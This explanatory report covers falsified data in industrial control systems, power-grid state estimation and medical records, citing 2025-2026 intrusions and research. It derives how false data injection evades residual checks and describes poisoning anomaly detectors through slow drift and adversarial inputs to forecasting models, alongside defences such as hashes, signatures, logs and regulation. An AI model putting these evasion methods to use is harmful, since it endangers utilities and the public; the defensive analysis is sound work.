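*Internet-accessible industrial control systems (ICS) abused by hacktivists* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2025) describes three incidents. Intruders tampered with pressure values at a water facility, which degraded service to the community. They manipulated a tank gauge at an oil and gas company and set off false alarms. On a farm, they manipulated the temperature and humidity in a grain-drying silo, which could have become unsafe if nobody had caught it in time. The agency does not specify whether the intruders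 changed the measurements or the target values that the equipment tries to maintain.

A clearer case of false readings came to light in May 2026, when hackers got into the gauges that monitor fuel tanks at petrol stations in several US states. The gauges were online without passwords. In some cases the hackers changed the displayed readings but not the amount of fuel, according to Lyngaas's CNN article *Hackers have breached tank readers at US gas stations*. The breaches caused no known damage, but experts and officials warned that such access could in theory let hackers hide a leak.

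Officials suspected Iran but had little forensic evidence. On 2 June, CISA and other federal agencies warned of the activity without attributing it to any state or group, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2026). The association told hospitals to take particular notice if they use such gauges to monitor medical gas.

The most serious findings are in the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory that seven US government bodies issued in April and updated on 22 July. Hackers connected over the internet to programmable logic controllers (PLCs) in water, energy and local government systems. They copied the PLCs' project files, which hold the control programs, then changed or deleted parts of the programs and manipulated the data on operators' screens. The changes "disabled critical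 shutdown and alarm logic", so equipment could enter an unsafe state without warning to the operators.

At one victim, the hackers' version of the file kept the instructions for normal operation and added others that overrode the safe limits, so the plant would have seemed to work as before. Copying the original file first presumably helped the hackers tell which parts to leave alone. The FBI reports disruption and financial loss at some of the organisations.

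In 2023 an Iranian-linked hacking group named CyberAv3ngers put slogans on the screens of US water utilities. By 2026 it had moved on to rewriting control programs and faking the values that operators see, according to ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026), which summarises research by the security company Palo Alto Networks. The company does not report that any water became unsafe.

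A wave of attacks that began on 27 July 2026 was more disruptive, but it mainly affected availability. Intruders changed the passwords and network addresses of PLCs at water utilities in at least seven states, and the utilities could no longer monitor or control the equipment, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The attacks caused flooding and a loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. Some utilities told customers to boil their water and ran their systems by hand, Lyngaas (2026) reported in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*.

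Press coverage tended to conflate this wave with the hidden changes described in the earlier advisory. In its report on the July attacks, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cited the 22 July warning about unsafe conditions that operators would not notice. But that warning came five days before the new wave, and most of the utilities attacked in July knew at once that something was wrong, though one organisation found altered control programs at several sites. The FBI and EPA did not name a country in their notice.

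### False data injection on a power grid

Power grids have had a defence against wrong readings for decades. A grid has more meters than it strictly needs, and a control-centre program called the state estimator combines their readings into one best estimate of the voltages and power flows. Control-room staff use this estimate to judge what might go wrong and how to respond, according to *Security of State Estimation in the Smart Grid*. A diagram in Kundur's lecture slides, *Cyber Security of the Smart Grid*, shows that the estimate also feeds the software that tests whether the grid could survive the loss of a line or a generator.

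In its simplest form, the estimator assumes that

z = Hx + e

where z is the list of meter readings, x is the unknown state of the grid, H describes how each reading depends on that state, and e contains small measurement errors. The least-squares estimate, x̂, is the state that makes the sum of the squared differences between the actual readings and the predicted ones, Hx̂, as small as possible. These differences are the residual, r = z − Hx̂. Its size is the square root of the sum of their squares, and a large residual means that the readings contradict one another.

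Take a grid with a single unknown, x = 10, and three meters with H = (1, 1, 2). Two meters measure x and the third measures twice x, so perfect meters read 10, 10 and 20. The least-squares estimate is

x̂ = (z₁ + z₂ + 2z₃) / 6

where 6 is 1² + 1² + 2². If someone changes the first reading to 13, the estimate becomes (13 + 10 + 40)/6 = 10.5. That estimate predicts readings of 10.5, 10.5 and 21, which don't match the actual ones. If the alarm goes off when the residual's size exceeds 1, it catches this attack.

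| Meter readings | Estimate of x | Predicted readings | Size of the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 20 (correct) | 10 | 10, 10, 20 | 0 |
| 13, 10, 20 | 10.5 | 10.5, 10.5, 21 | 2.7 |
| 13, 13, 26 | 13 | 13, 13, 26 | 0 |
| 13, 13, 20 | 11 | 11, 11, 22 | 3.5 |

*False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed that deliberate tampering can pass such a check, although the check had seemed able to stop it. Someone who adds 3, 3 and 6 to the readings produces 13, 13 and 26, which are what accurate meters would show if x were 13. The residual is therefore zero, even though the estimate is 30% too high.

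The same trick works for any H. If an attacker adds Hc to the readings, where c is the error the attacker wants, the estimate shifts from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the old residual. Real meters are never perfect, but this doesn't expose the attack. If the honest readings are 10.2, 9.9 and 20.1, the estimate is 10.05 and the residual is (0.15, −0.15, 0). After the attacker adds 3, 3 and 6, the estimate is 13.05 and the residual is still (0.15, −0.15, 0).

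### What one protected meter does

Suppose the grid's owner protects the third meter so that nobody can tamper with its reading of 20. If the attacker raises the other two readings to 13, the estimate becomes 11 and the residual is 3.5, well above the alarm threshold. The earlier kind of hidden attack is no longer possible, because any shift in x would have to change the third meter's reading too.

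The attacker can still shift the estimate slightly while staying under the threshold. With otherwise perfect meters, raising the first two readings by 0.86 each keeps the residual just below 1 and moves the estimate by 0.29. If the owner had protected the first meter instead of the third, the attacker could have moved the estimate by about 0.91. The third meter is the better one to protect because its reading responds most strongly to x.

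One protected meter is enough here only because there is one unknown. In a grid with m meters and n unknowns, an attacker who controls k meters needs a shift c that leaves the other m − k readings unchanged. That gives m − k equations in n unknowns, which always have a solution other than zero if m − k is smaller than n. So an attack that leaves the residual unchanged always exists when

k ≥ m − n + 1

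In the example, this means all three meters. With 300 meters and 100 unknowns, it means any 201 meters. Far fewer can be enough if the attacker picks them well, because each reading depends only on the part of the grid near the meter. To rule out every perfectly hidden attack, the owner would have to protect at least 100 well-chosen meters.

### What an attack on a real grid would take

An attacker needs to know H, which depends on how the lines connect, their electrical properties and which circuit breakers are open. H changes when operators switch lines in or out of service, so an attack based on an old layout may leave a visible residual. The attacker also has to alter the right readings together, by controlling the meters, the communication links or the control centre's computers. An attacker who controls those computers may have simpler ways to do damage.

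Liu and colleagues used a linear model to simulate their attacks on standard test grids with up to 300 buses, the points where lines meet. Real grids follow nonlinear equations, so a large shift that adds no residual in the linear model can add some in practice.

A wrong estimate of a grid's state causes a blackout only if it leads an operator or a program to do something harmful, such as overloading a line that seems to have spare capacity. In the best-known attack on a grid, in Ukraine in 2015, intruders opened circuit breakers through the control software, so they did not need to mislead anyone. No public report appears to confirm a false data injection attack on the state estimator of a working grid.

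### AI models that read the measurements

Power companies and other infrastructure operators increasingly feed their measurements to machine-learning models. Most of these models predict or classify, while language models appear mainly in business networks, according to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). A model that learns from measurements creates a new vulnerability, because a falsified reading can affect its current output and also become a training example.

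**Demand forecasting.** Grid operators decide in advance which power stations to run, so they need to forecast demand. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Load Forecasting Models under Data Integrity Attacks*, Luo, Hong and Fang (2018) multiplied randomly chosen values in a real record of demand by random factors, trained four types of model on the result and forecast demand a year ahead. Support vector regression was the most robust, followed closely by ordinary linear regression, but all four failed when the corruption was large. An attacker who chose the values carefully, rather than at random, could probably do more harm with fewer changes, as in the label-flipping experiments on classifiers.

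Falsifying a model's live inputs may be easier than corrupting its training data. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) changed only the temperatures that a model received from an online weather service. They could push the demand forecast up or down without knowing how the model worked. For example, if a model adds 200 megawatts of demand for each degree the temperature rises, a temperature forecast that is 2 degrees too low makes the demand forecast 400 megawatts too low.

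Fault and intrusion detectors learn how sensor readings normally move together and raise an alarm when that pattern breaks. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, tested one such detector on data from a small-scale water distribution system built for research. It flagged 68% of the attack data, but only 12% after they falsified 4 of the 82 sensor readings to look normal to it.

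They also tried replaying old readings, as Stuxnet did. This worked badly unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the readings, because the replayed values no longer matched the genuine ones. A replay can be enough to fool an operator watching a few dials, so this attack was harder to carry out against the model.

Detectors need regular retraining because normal readings change as equipment ages. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) exploited this in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* by feeding a detector false sensor readings during retraining, so that it later missed attacks. As a simplified example, suppose a detector flags any reading more than 10% above last month's average, and an intruder raises a reading by 5% each month. After six months the reading is 34% above its original value (1.05⁶ ≈ 1.34) and has never triggered an alarm.

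**Weather forecasting.** Grids, airlines and emergency services depend on weather forecasts, which the US National Hurricane Center now produces partly with AI models. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025), Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck attacked GenCast, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the weather step by step from current conditions. By changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, they made it falsely predict hurricanes, heat waves and heavy rain. They compare this to tampering with the data from a single satellite. The changes were statistically indistinguishable from ordinary noise.

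A real attacker would face further obstacles. Weather centres first combine their observations into an estimate of the atmosphere, using a method related to the least squares used in power grids, and reject readings that disagree too much with the rest. Human forecasters also compare several models, including ones that calculate the weather from physics. A fabricated hurricane in only one model would look suspicious, though a modest error in the track of a real hurricane might not. The experiment altered live measurements, so it doesn't show how hard it would be to poison the decades of weather records that such models learn from.

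### No known failure from poisoned training data

No one appears to have publicly traced an infrastructure failure to poisoned training data. The Canadian and US cases involved displays, settings and control programs, and none of the official accounts mentions an AI model trained on false data. The experiments on forecasting and detection took place on computers or used data from test equipment.

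*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". Its four main cases are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users taught to write offensive messages in 2016; the manipulation of Wikipedia and a public image collection; the pro-Kremlin Pravda network; and a research experiment on doses of the blood thinner warfarin. None of these is an infrastructure failure, and the study's passages on power grids describe what could happen.

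### The case for worrying, and the reply

Hershkovitz gives three reasons why poisoning would be especially dangerous in infrastructure. A poisoned model can mismanage a whole network, whereas a broken part would affect one site. People may not notice the model's errors because they look like normal variation or worn equipment. Digital and physical systems are also so closely connected that a failure in one can spread to others, as when a power cut affects hospitals.

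A poisoned forecast could leave a grid unprepared for a surge in demand during a heat wave, or a detector could rank the early signs of a fault too low. A backdoor could also stay inactive until a crisis triggers it, and one poisoned public model could reach many operators who build on it.

A wrong model has a limited effect on a well-designed power system. Grid operators correct their forecasts against actual demand throughout the day and keep power stations in reserve. Relays disconnect overloaded equipment regardless of the forecast, and engineers can compare a suspicious reading with a second sensor or send someone to check.

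A grid's reserve capacity would usually cover the error from a poisoned demand forecast, but it might not if a power station failed at the same time. Suppose a grid needs 10,000 megawatts on a hot afternoon and has 800 in reserve. If a poisoned model forecasts 5% too little, the grid is 500 megawatts short and the reserve covers it. If a 600-megawatt power station fails in the same hour, the shortfall is 1,100 megawatts, and the operators have to find another 300 or cut off some customers. An attacker with a backdoor might be able to choose the day the forecast is wrong. But the attack still depends on another failure happening at the same time, and operators already plan for forecasts that are wrong for ordinary reasons.

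Redundant sensors only help if the attacker can't falsify all their readings together. Three sensors that report through the same programmable logic controller (PLC) amount to a single source once an intruder controls the PLC.

Human operators are also a weaker safeguard against false readings than they were against the July attacks, because an operator whose screen shows normal values has no reason to switch to manual operation. In the July attacks, operators knew they had lost their view of the equipment, and according to the FBI and EPA, the extent of the harm to a utility depended partly on whether it could make that switch.

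The two sides also disagree about what the lack of incidents means. If poisoning looks like ordinary model error, as Hershkovitz argues, some cases may have gone unrecognised. That is a good reason not to read too much into the lack of incidents, but it gives no reason to think that cases have occurred. In the intrusions of 2025 and 2026, attackers who could reach industrial equipment changed settings, programs and displays directly. Poisoning a model is slower and its effects are harder to predict, so it makes most sense for an attacker who can't reach the equipment or who wants the failure to look like an accident.

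### Official guidance on AI in industrial control

On 3 December 2025 CISA and eight partner agencies, from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary. Several of its recommendations bear directly on false data:

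- Operators should know where their training data are stored, keep them under their own control and limit who can change them.
- Staff should learn to check a model's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or voltage readings and their own senses.
- AI should have little active control over equipment without a human in the loop, and language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".
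- Operators should set thresholds at which the plant goes back to conventional automation or manual control.
- The control network should send data out to the AI system, so that the AI system does not need permanent access to the network.
- Operators should record the model's inputs and outputs, and define a known good state to which they can return.

CISA and its partners also want suppliers to disclose the AI features in their products and let operators switch them off. They warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand, which would remove the safeguard that limited the harm in July. For a small waterworks with a few employees, maintaining those skills and testing a model on separate equipment may be harder than buying the model.

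The agencies mention data poisoning as a risk but do not explain how to detect it or how accurate a detector should be. They also recommend continuously updating models with new operating data to make them more precise. This is sensible when equipment changes, but Kravchik and colleagues exploited the same kind of updating. Before the model learns from new readings, an operator who follows the advice needs to check them against a source that an intruder in the control network can't change.

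## Keeping data intact: origin records, checks, backups and legal duties

To check new readings before a model learns from them, an operator needs something trustworthy to compare them with. For a stored dataset, this can be a short fingerprint calculated while the file was still good. Fingerprints, signatures, logs and saved versions can all reveal later changes to the data, but not that the data were false from the start.

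### Hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code called a hash. One common function, SHA-256, works as follows:

1. The software treats the file as one long string of bits and cuts it into blocks of 512, padding the last one.
2. It starts with a fixed number of 256 bits and scrambles the first block into it.
3. It scrambles each later block into the result of the previous step.
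4. The number left after the last block is the hash, which people usually write as 64 letters and digits.

A tiny change to a file produces a completely different hash. The SHA-256 hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. No publicly known method can make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash, so a recipient who recalculates the hash and gets a match can treat the file as identical to the original.

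Simpler codes can detect accidental changes, but an attacker can get around them. Suppose a check adds up three readings, 6, 2 and 5, to get 13. If a fault turns the 2 into a 3, the sum becomes 14, which reveals the error. But an attacker who changes the 2 to a 3 can also change the 6 to a 5, so that the sum is still 13. The cyclic redundancy check (CRC), which many devices use to catch transmission errors, is more elaborate but has the same weakness. *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (FDA, 2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, advises manufacturers not to rely on CRCs for security.

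Hashes are the main defence against attackers who buy lapsed web addresses listed in public datasets and change what those addresses serve. *AI Data Security* (NSA, 2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK, reports that an attacker could buy enough lapsed addresses to poison some datasets for as little as $60. It recommends that whoever compiles the list record a hash of each item, and that everyone who downloads the items discard any that no longer match. This also discards legitimate pictures that a website's owner has resized.

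The method doesn't work for pages that a crawler collects for the first time, because there is no earlier version to compare them with. For Wikipedia, which people edit constantly, the NSA suggests copying the pages in random order, or freezing edits long enough for reviewers to check them before a copy is released. Either step makes it harder to slip in a false edit just before the copy is made, but reviewers still have to recognise the edit as false.

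### Digital signatures

An intruder who can replace a file can often replace the hash published beside it so that the two match. A digital signature prevents this. The hospital's software creates two linked numbers, a private key that the hospital keeps secret and a public key that it gives to everyone. The software signs a dataset by calculating its hash and combining the hash with the private key. A recipient recalculates the hash and uses the public key to test whether the signature fits it. An intruder without the private key can't produce a signature that passes.

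Anyone can check a digital signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one. With the secret-key tags used to detect altered messages, the same key creates and checks a tag, so anyone able to check a tag could also forge one.

NSA recommends signing the original version of a dataset and having each person who revises it sign the revision. It also recommends signature methods that can resist quantum computers, which matters for medical archives that must stay trustworthy for decades. Signatures depend on the private key staying secret, and an employee who is entitled to use the key can still sign a false file.

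### Logs and versions

Access control limits who can change the data. At the hospital with the radiology model, doctors might be able to add reports to the archive, while only two people can edit the training set. An intruder then has fewer accounts to steal that can change the training set, but the hospital still has to trust those two people.

Logging changes to the data makes it possible to check them later. Each entry records the time, the user, the old and new values, and the reason for the change. To protect the log itself, the software can include in each entry a hash of the previous one. If someone later rewrites entry 40, its hash will no longer match the one stored in entry 41. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate the hash in every entry from 41 onwards, which is possible for someone who controls the computer that holds the log. But if the hospital sends the latest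 hash to an outside organisation every night, the rewritten log will not match the hash that organisation holds.

To connect the log to the model, the hospital saves each revision of the training set as a new version with its own hash, and notes which version each model was trained on. If someone finds 40 false reports that were added in version 12, the hospital knows which models to withdraw. The NSA applies versioning even to routine changes such as cropping an image, and recommends stopping a training run if the database fails its signature check.

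### A signed file of invented patients

Suppose someone invents 5,000 stroke patients, puts them in a table and uploads it to a hospital's research database. The software hashes and signs the table, and the log records one upload by an authorised user. Two years later, a researcher downloads version 1.0. The hash matches, the signature is valid and the unbroken log shows no changes since the upload, even though the patients were invented.

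| What happened | Hash published beside the file | Digital signature | Log of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disk fault altered a value after signing | Fails | Fails | Shows no such change |
| An outsider replaced the file and its hash | Passes | Fails | Shows no such change, if the outsider couldn't edit it |
| An employee falsified a record and signed the new version | Passes | Passes | Shows who changed what, but not that it is false |
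| Someone invented the patients before uploading | Passes | Passes | Shows one ordinary upload |

The checks have worked correctly, because the file is exactly what the user uploaded. FDA makes this distinction for medical devices, saying that cryptographic checks "verify data integrity, but do not verify data validity", with "integrity" used in its narrow sense. NSA gives a similar warning about content credentials, which are signed labels recording a picture's origin and edits. They help a viewer judge whether the picture is authentic but don't establish that what it shows is true.

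Better cryptography would therefore not have helped with the stroke and diabetes tables on Kaggle. A signature might have made things worse if researchers had taken a "verified" mark on the file to mean that someone had checked that the patients were real.

### What a usable origin record contains

A provenance record helps detect invented patients because readers can check its details against sources outside the file. For example, if the record names a hospital, a reader can ask the hospital to confirm that the data came from there.

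The *TRIPOD+AI statement*, published in 2024, lists what researchers should report about medical prediction models. It has 27 main items, divided into 52 subitems, and about a third of the main items concern where the data came from and what happened to them. The examples below use an invented set of chest X-rays.

| What the checklist asks for | Example of an entry | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
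| Source of the data and reason for using it | Routine X-rays from a hospital archive | The hospital |
| Dates of collection | 3 January 2022 to 30 June 2025 | Time stamps in the archive |
| Setting, with number and location of centres | Two named hospitals | Their radiology departments |
| Eligibility | Adults with a cough and fever | Referral letters |
| How and when the outcome was assessed | Two radiologists, within a day of the X-ray | Signed reports |
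| Preparation and quality checks | 412 duplicates removed | The two saved versions |
| Handling of missing data | Smoking status missing for 3%, left blank | The original charts |
| Ethical approval | Name of the committee and its reference number | The committee |

The last column isn't part of the checklist, but the record is much weaker without it, because TRIPOD+AI is a reporting guide and nobody verifies the answers. An ethics committee's reference number is more useful than a vague source, such as the clinics in Bangladesh that two of the Kaggle papers named, because a reader can check with one email whether the number is genuine.

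The entry on how the data were prepared matters as much as the entries on where they came from, because processing can turn good data into false numbers, as it did in the cancer study.

### Record-keeping in drug research

Drug regulators have faced the same problem for longer, and they ask for evidence to be recorded as the data are produced. Rosa (2024), in slides for the FDA, defines data integrity partly through five properties abbreviated as ALCOA: attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original (or a true copy) and accurate. *ALCOA-C principles*, a guide for people who run clinical trials, notes that the current international standard for such trials, ICH E6(R3), adds "complete".

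"Attributable" means that a reader can tell who made each observation. According to *ALCOA+ Principles*, an electronic record system should itself identify the user and stamp the date and time, and any change should come with a name, date and reason. The European Medicines Agency defines an audit trail as a process that captures such changes "without obliterating the original record". In the invented drug trial, an audit trail would show the 15 altered outcomes as 15 edits, probably from one account, with the old outcomes still readable beside the new ones.

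"Contemporaneous" means that staff record an observation when they make it. The person who invented 5,000 patients would find this property the hardest to fake. Real patients arrive over months or years, so their records have time stamps spread over the same period, with gaps at weekends and holidays. The invented records would all have time stamps from one afternoon. To avoid this, the inventor would have to enter false patients day by day for years, or control the clock that sets the time stamps.

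"Original" refers to the first record of an observation, in any form. The definition of source records in ICH E6(R3), which the professional body ACRP reproduces, covers patients' charts, pharmacy records and data from wearable sensors, together with their metadata (data about the data, such as time stamps). An auditor can compare the database with these sources. A table on a public website usually has no such sources attached, and their absence is a bigger obstacle to checking it than any missing signature.

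"Accurate" is the only property that no one can establish from the paperwork alone. A nurse can write down a wrong blood pressure promptly, legibly and under the right name. The other properties make false entries harder to produce and easier to trace, but someone still has to compare the record with a patient, a sample or a second measurement.

### When every backup is tainted

Suppose a hospital makes a backup of its records every night and keeps each copy for 30 days. Today staff discover that an intruder began altering records 90 days ago. The oldest backup is from 30 days ago, so it already contains

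90 − 30 = 60 days of tampering

and each of the other 29 copies contains more. The backups would have been useful against ransomware, which victims notice at once. Against quiet tampering, a clean copy exists only if the hospital keeps copies for longer than the tampering goes unnoticed.

Nobody can know in advance how long a problem will go undetected. Abtahi and colleagues estimate 6 to 12 months for some attacks, far longer than 30 days of backups would cover. The VA's coding fault went unnoticed for about 29 months.

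Keeping two years of nightly backups would mean 730 copies. A common compromise is to keep 30 nightly copies and 24 monthly ones, for a total of 54. The newest clean copy may then predate the tampering by up to a month, so in the example it could be 120 days old. If staff make 200 changes to the records each day, restoring that copy would erase up to

120 × 200 = 24,000 changes

nearly all of them genuine. For a hospital that is treating patients, this could be more dangerous than the tampering.

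A change log largely solves this problem. The hospital restores the old copy on a separate computer and has software repeat the logged changes in order, leaving out those from the account the intruder used. If that account made 300 of the 24,000 changes, staff have 300 to check by hand. This works less well if the intruder used many people's accounts, or bypassed the log by changing the database files directly. In the second case, any difference between the rebuilt and current records is suspect unless it matches a logged change.

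An offline copy, kept on a disconnected disk, adds protection against an intruder who tries to alter or delete the backups, but it doesn't extend the 30 days. If the hospital reuses the same disk each month, the altered records will overwrite the last good copy.

Paper originals, like those at the Washtenaw County jail, don't depend on the backup schedule, provided they aren't fresh printouts of the database. But they are slow to search, and sensors don't produce paper records. For a water tank, the nearest equivalent is a separate recorder that the control network can't write to.

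The model needs its own recovery plan. Suppose the hospital fine-tuned its radiology model on the archive 200, 110 and 20 days ago, and the tampering began 90 days ago. Only the newest version was trained on altered records. If the hospital kept the version from 110 days ago, it can put that version back into service the same day. If it kept only the newest, it has to repair the archive before training again.

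### What privacy rules make harder

Several of these protections involve keeping more data for longer, which can conflict with privacy law. European law limits how long an organisation may keep personal data and gives people a right to erasure, with exceptions. Keeping two years of old copies also increases the amount of data that could be stolen. Erasure is difficult with an append-only log, which is useful because nobody can delete its entries. One solution is to keep names and diagnoses out of the log and store only hashes and record numbers. Another is to encrypt each patient's data with a separate key and destroy that key when the patient asks for erasure. With either method, an auditor can no longer check the contents of an erased entry.

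Removing names also cuts the link to the original records. A researcher who receives an anonymous table can't go back to a patient's chart, so the hospital has to keep a protected list that links the table to the charts, and an auditor has to work inside the hospital. NSA recommends masking, which replaces sensitive details with "inauthentic but realistic information". Masking helps protect confidentiality, but a masked record won't match its source, so anyone who later compares them will need to know which fields were masked.

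Privacy rules also discourage hospitals from combining their records, which may be the only way to spot the scripted patients in the scenario by Abtahi and colleagues.

### Advice from the security agencies

The NSA guidance is the most detailed official advice on protecting training data, but it's voluntary. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) says that federal agencies, defence companies and infrastructure operators are "encouraged" to review it. Besides the hashes, signatures and logs already described, the guidance advises organisations to use data from authoritative sources where possible, to store data on certified devices, and to consider requiring suppliers to certify that their datasets and models are free of known compromised data. A supplier that has never checked for poisoning could still give this certificate, because it covers only known compromises.

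If a dataset contains few poisoned examples, NSA suggests adding enough clean ones to outnumber them. This is sound advice for poisoning that does general damage, but experiments published since suggest that it gives little protection against backdoors.

NSA also suggests trusting an item from the web only when many different websites carry it, since an attacker would have to poison all of them. This would stop a lone prankster but would do less against an operation like the Pravda network, which publishes through many sites of its own, unless the developer can tell that the sites belong together. The guidance also treats a gradual change in a model's inputs or performance as more likely to be natural drift than an attack. That may be true in most cases, but an intruder who knows the rule can make an attack look like drift by raising a reading a few percent a month, as in the poisoning of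 industrial detectors.

### Who is bound by what

| Source of the duty | Whom it concerns | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| NSA guidance on AI data, May 2025 | Mainly US agencies, defence companies and infrastructure operators | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Makers of medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet | Yes, already |
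| FDA cybersecurity guidance, February 2026 | Makers of medical devices | No, but FDA reviewers use it |
| US manufacturing rules for drugs | Drug makers | Yes, already |
| TRIPOD+AI | Researchers who publish medical prediction models | Only if a journal requires it |

According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage their training, validation and testing data in ways that address how the data were collected, where they came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, and what gaps remain. The data must be "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. The Commission's summary on the same page, which has no legal force, omits the qualification and describes the data as simply "free of errors", which no large dataset could be.

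Article 15 covers security and names data poisoning. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data and "model poisoning", which means tampering with pretrained components used in the system. Neither article prescribes hashes, signatures or any particular test. A provider that trained a stroke model on a table of unknown origin would have trouble complying with Article 10 because it could not describe where the data came from, even if nobody ever proved that the patients were made up.

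These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start for many systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed areas such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The law firm notes that one reason for the delay was that many of the technical standards are still unfinished.

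The amendment also narrows the meaning of "safety component", one of the main grounds for classifying a system as high-risk. AI that only assists users or improves performance doesn't automatically qualify if its failure creates no risk to health or safety. A power company might therefore argue that its demand forecast is exempt because reserves and relays would prevent an error from causing harm, but it's unclear whether a regulator would agree.

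In Europe, makers of AI-enabled medical devices will have to comply with both the AI Act and existing device law, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. The industry association MedTech Europe (2026) had lobbied for the AI requirements to be applied through device law alone. Having to meet two sets of rules in parallel is a fair concern for a small company, but it isn't an argument against checking data. The amendment lets the Commission limit the AI Act where a sector's own law has equivalent requirements for AI, so some of the overlap may disappear.

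The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its current cybersecurity guidance for medical devices on 3 February 2026. It was a minor revision to match a new regulation on manufacturers' quality systems, according to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026). The guidance recommends, but does not require, that devices check all incoming data for tampering, reject values outside safe limits, store security logs outside the device, and let an authorised user restore trusted settings.

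Section 524B is legally binding. It requires makers of internet-capable devices to plan for newly discovered vulnerabilities, supply patches and list the software components in their products. FDA's guidance describes how to comply, so ignoring it has consequences. In one of the agency's examples, a maker of alarm software for nurses' stations can't show adequate protection against a recent threat, and FDA would probably refuse clearance. However, the recommendations on data integrity concern the data a device receives and stores, so a radiology model could meet all of them and still have been trained on false labels.

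Drug makers have older and stricter duties. Rosa notes that breaches of data integrity may violate manufacturing rules, which are law. According to an FDA adviser in PDA's *U.S. FDA Continues Data Integrity Focus*, a company must have a strategy for keeping its data complete, consistent and accurate, but can choose one that fits the risk. A university group that downloads a table and publishes a prediction model has no comparable obligation. The AI Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so it would not have covered most of the papers based on the Kaggle tables.

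### Journals and repositories

That leaves journals and data repositories as the main checkpoint for academic work. Gibson and colleagues recommend that both require provenance reporting, and QUT (2026) extends the recommendation to funders.

Voluntary reporting has not worked well. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, a systematic review, found "notably low" adherence to the TRIPOD guidelines, with machine-learning models doing significantly worse than conventional statistical ones. Many of these models may predate the 2024 checklist, so the comparison is a little unfair to them, but the missing details were often basic, and some papers did not make clear which measurements the final model used. The statistician Gary Collins, who worked on both TRIPOD+AI and the Kaggle study, notes in slides that journals often expect a statement on data sharing,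 yet researchers rarely share the data. Collins wants these statements to go beyond "available upon reasonable request".

Even when patient records are confidential and can't be published, a journal can refuse to review a clinical model until the authors name the source of the data and give an ethics reference, and an editor can write to the hospital to check. This takes perhaps an hour per paper, and retracting one of the Kaggle papers probably took far longer.

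The repository Kaggle hosts more than 550,000 datasets, according to The Medical Republic. Spending ten minutes on each would take one employee about 92,000 hours, or more than 50 years of full-time work. A compulsory form would take much less staff time. Uploaders would choose between "collected from patients", "synthetic" and "unknown", and name a source if they chose the first. Some would lie, but a false statement would give the site a reason to remove the dataset, a reason it lacked for the stroke and diabetes tables.

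### Costs for small laboratories and open data

The basic tools cost little. Software for hashes is free and takes seconds to run on an ordinary file. Versions need storage, but much less than one might expect. For an archive of one terabyte, 24 full monthly copies take up 24 terabytes. If only 1% of the archive changes each month, storing one full copy and the changes takes

1 + 24 × 0.01 = 1.24 terabytes

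though damage to the one full copy would then ruin every version, so a careful laboratory would keep two.

Staff time is the larger expense. Someone has to manage the keys, review the log and test whether the backups can be restored, and a group of four researchers may have nobody to do it. The amended AI Act gives small companies simpler paperwork, but White & Case points out that most of the substantive requirements stay the same.

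The NSA advises organisations that lack the resources to vet web-crawled data not to use it until some form of trust infrastructure exists. Taken literally, this would leave web-scale training to the largest companies, whose own filters are far from perfect, as the recited RT article showed. A small laboratory can reduce its risk more cheaply by using a fixed, hashed copy of a dataset that other groups have already examined, although the copy would still contain any faults those groups missed.

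Formal certificates could do more harm to open data than the other measures. A volunteer who shares a dataset can say where it came from and what is missing, but may not want to guarantee that it contains nothing false. If journals and companies insisted on a guarantee, many volunteers would stop sharing, and researchers would have fewer independent datasets for testing one another's models. A requirement to state the origin, with "unknown" as a permitted answer, avoids this. Students could still practise with a dataset marked "unknown", and a journal could decline a stroke model built on it.

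## Finding poisoned data and training models that tolerate it

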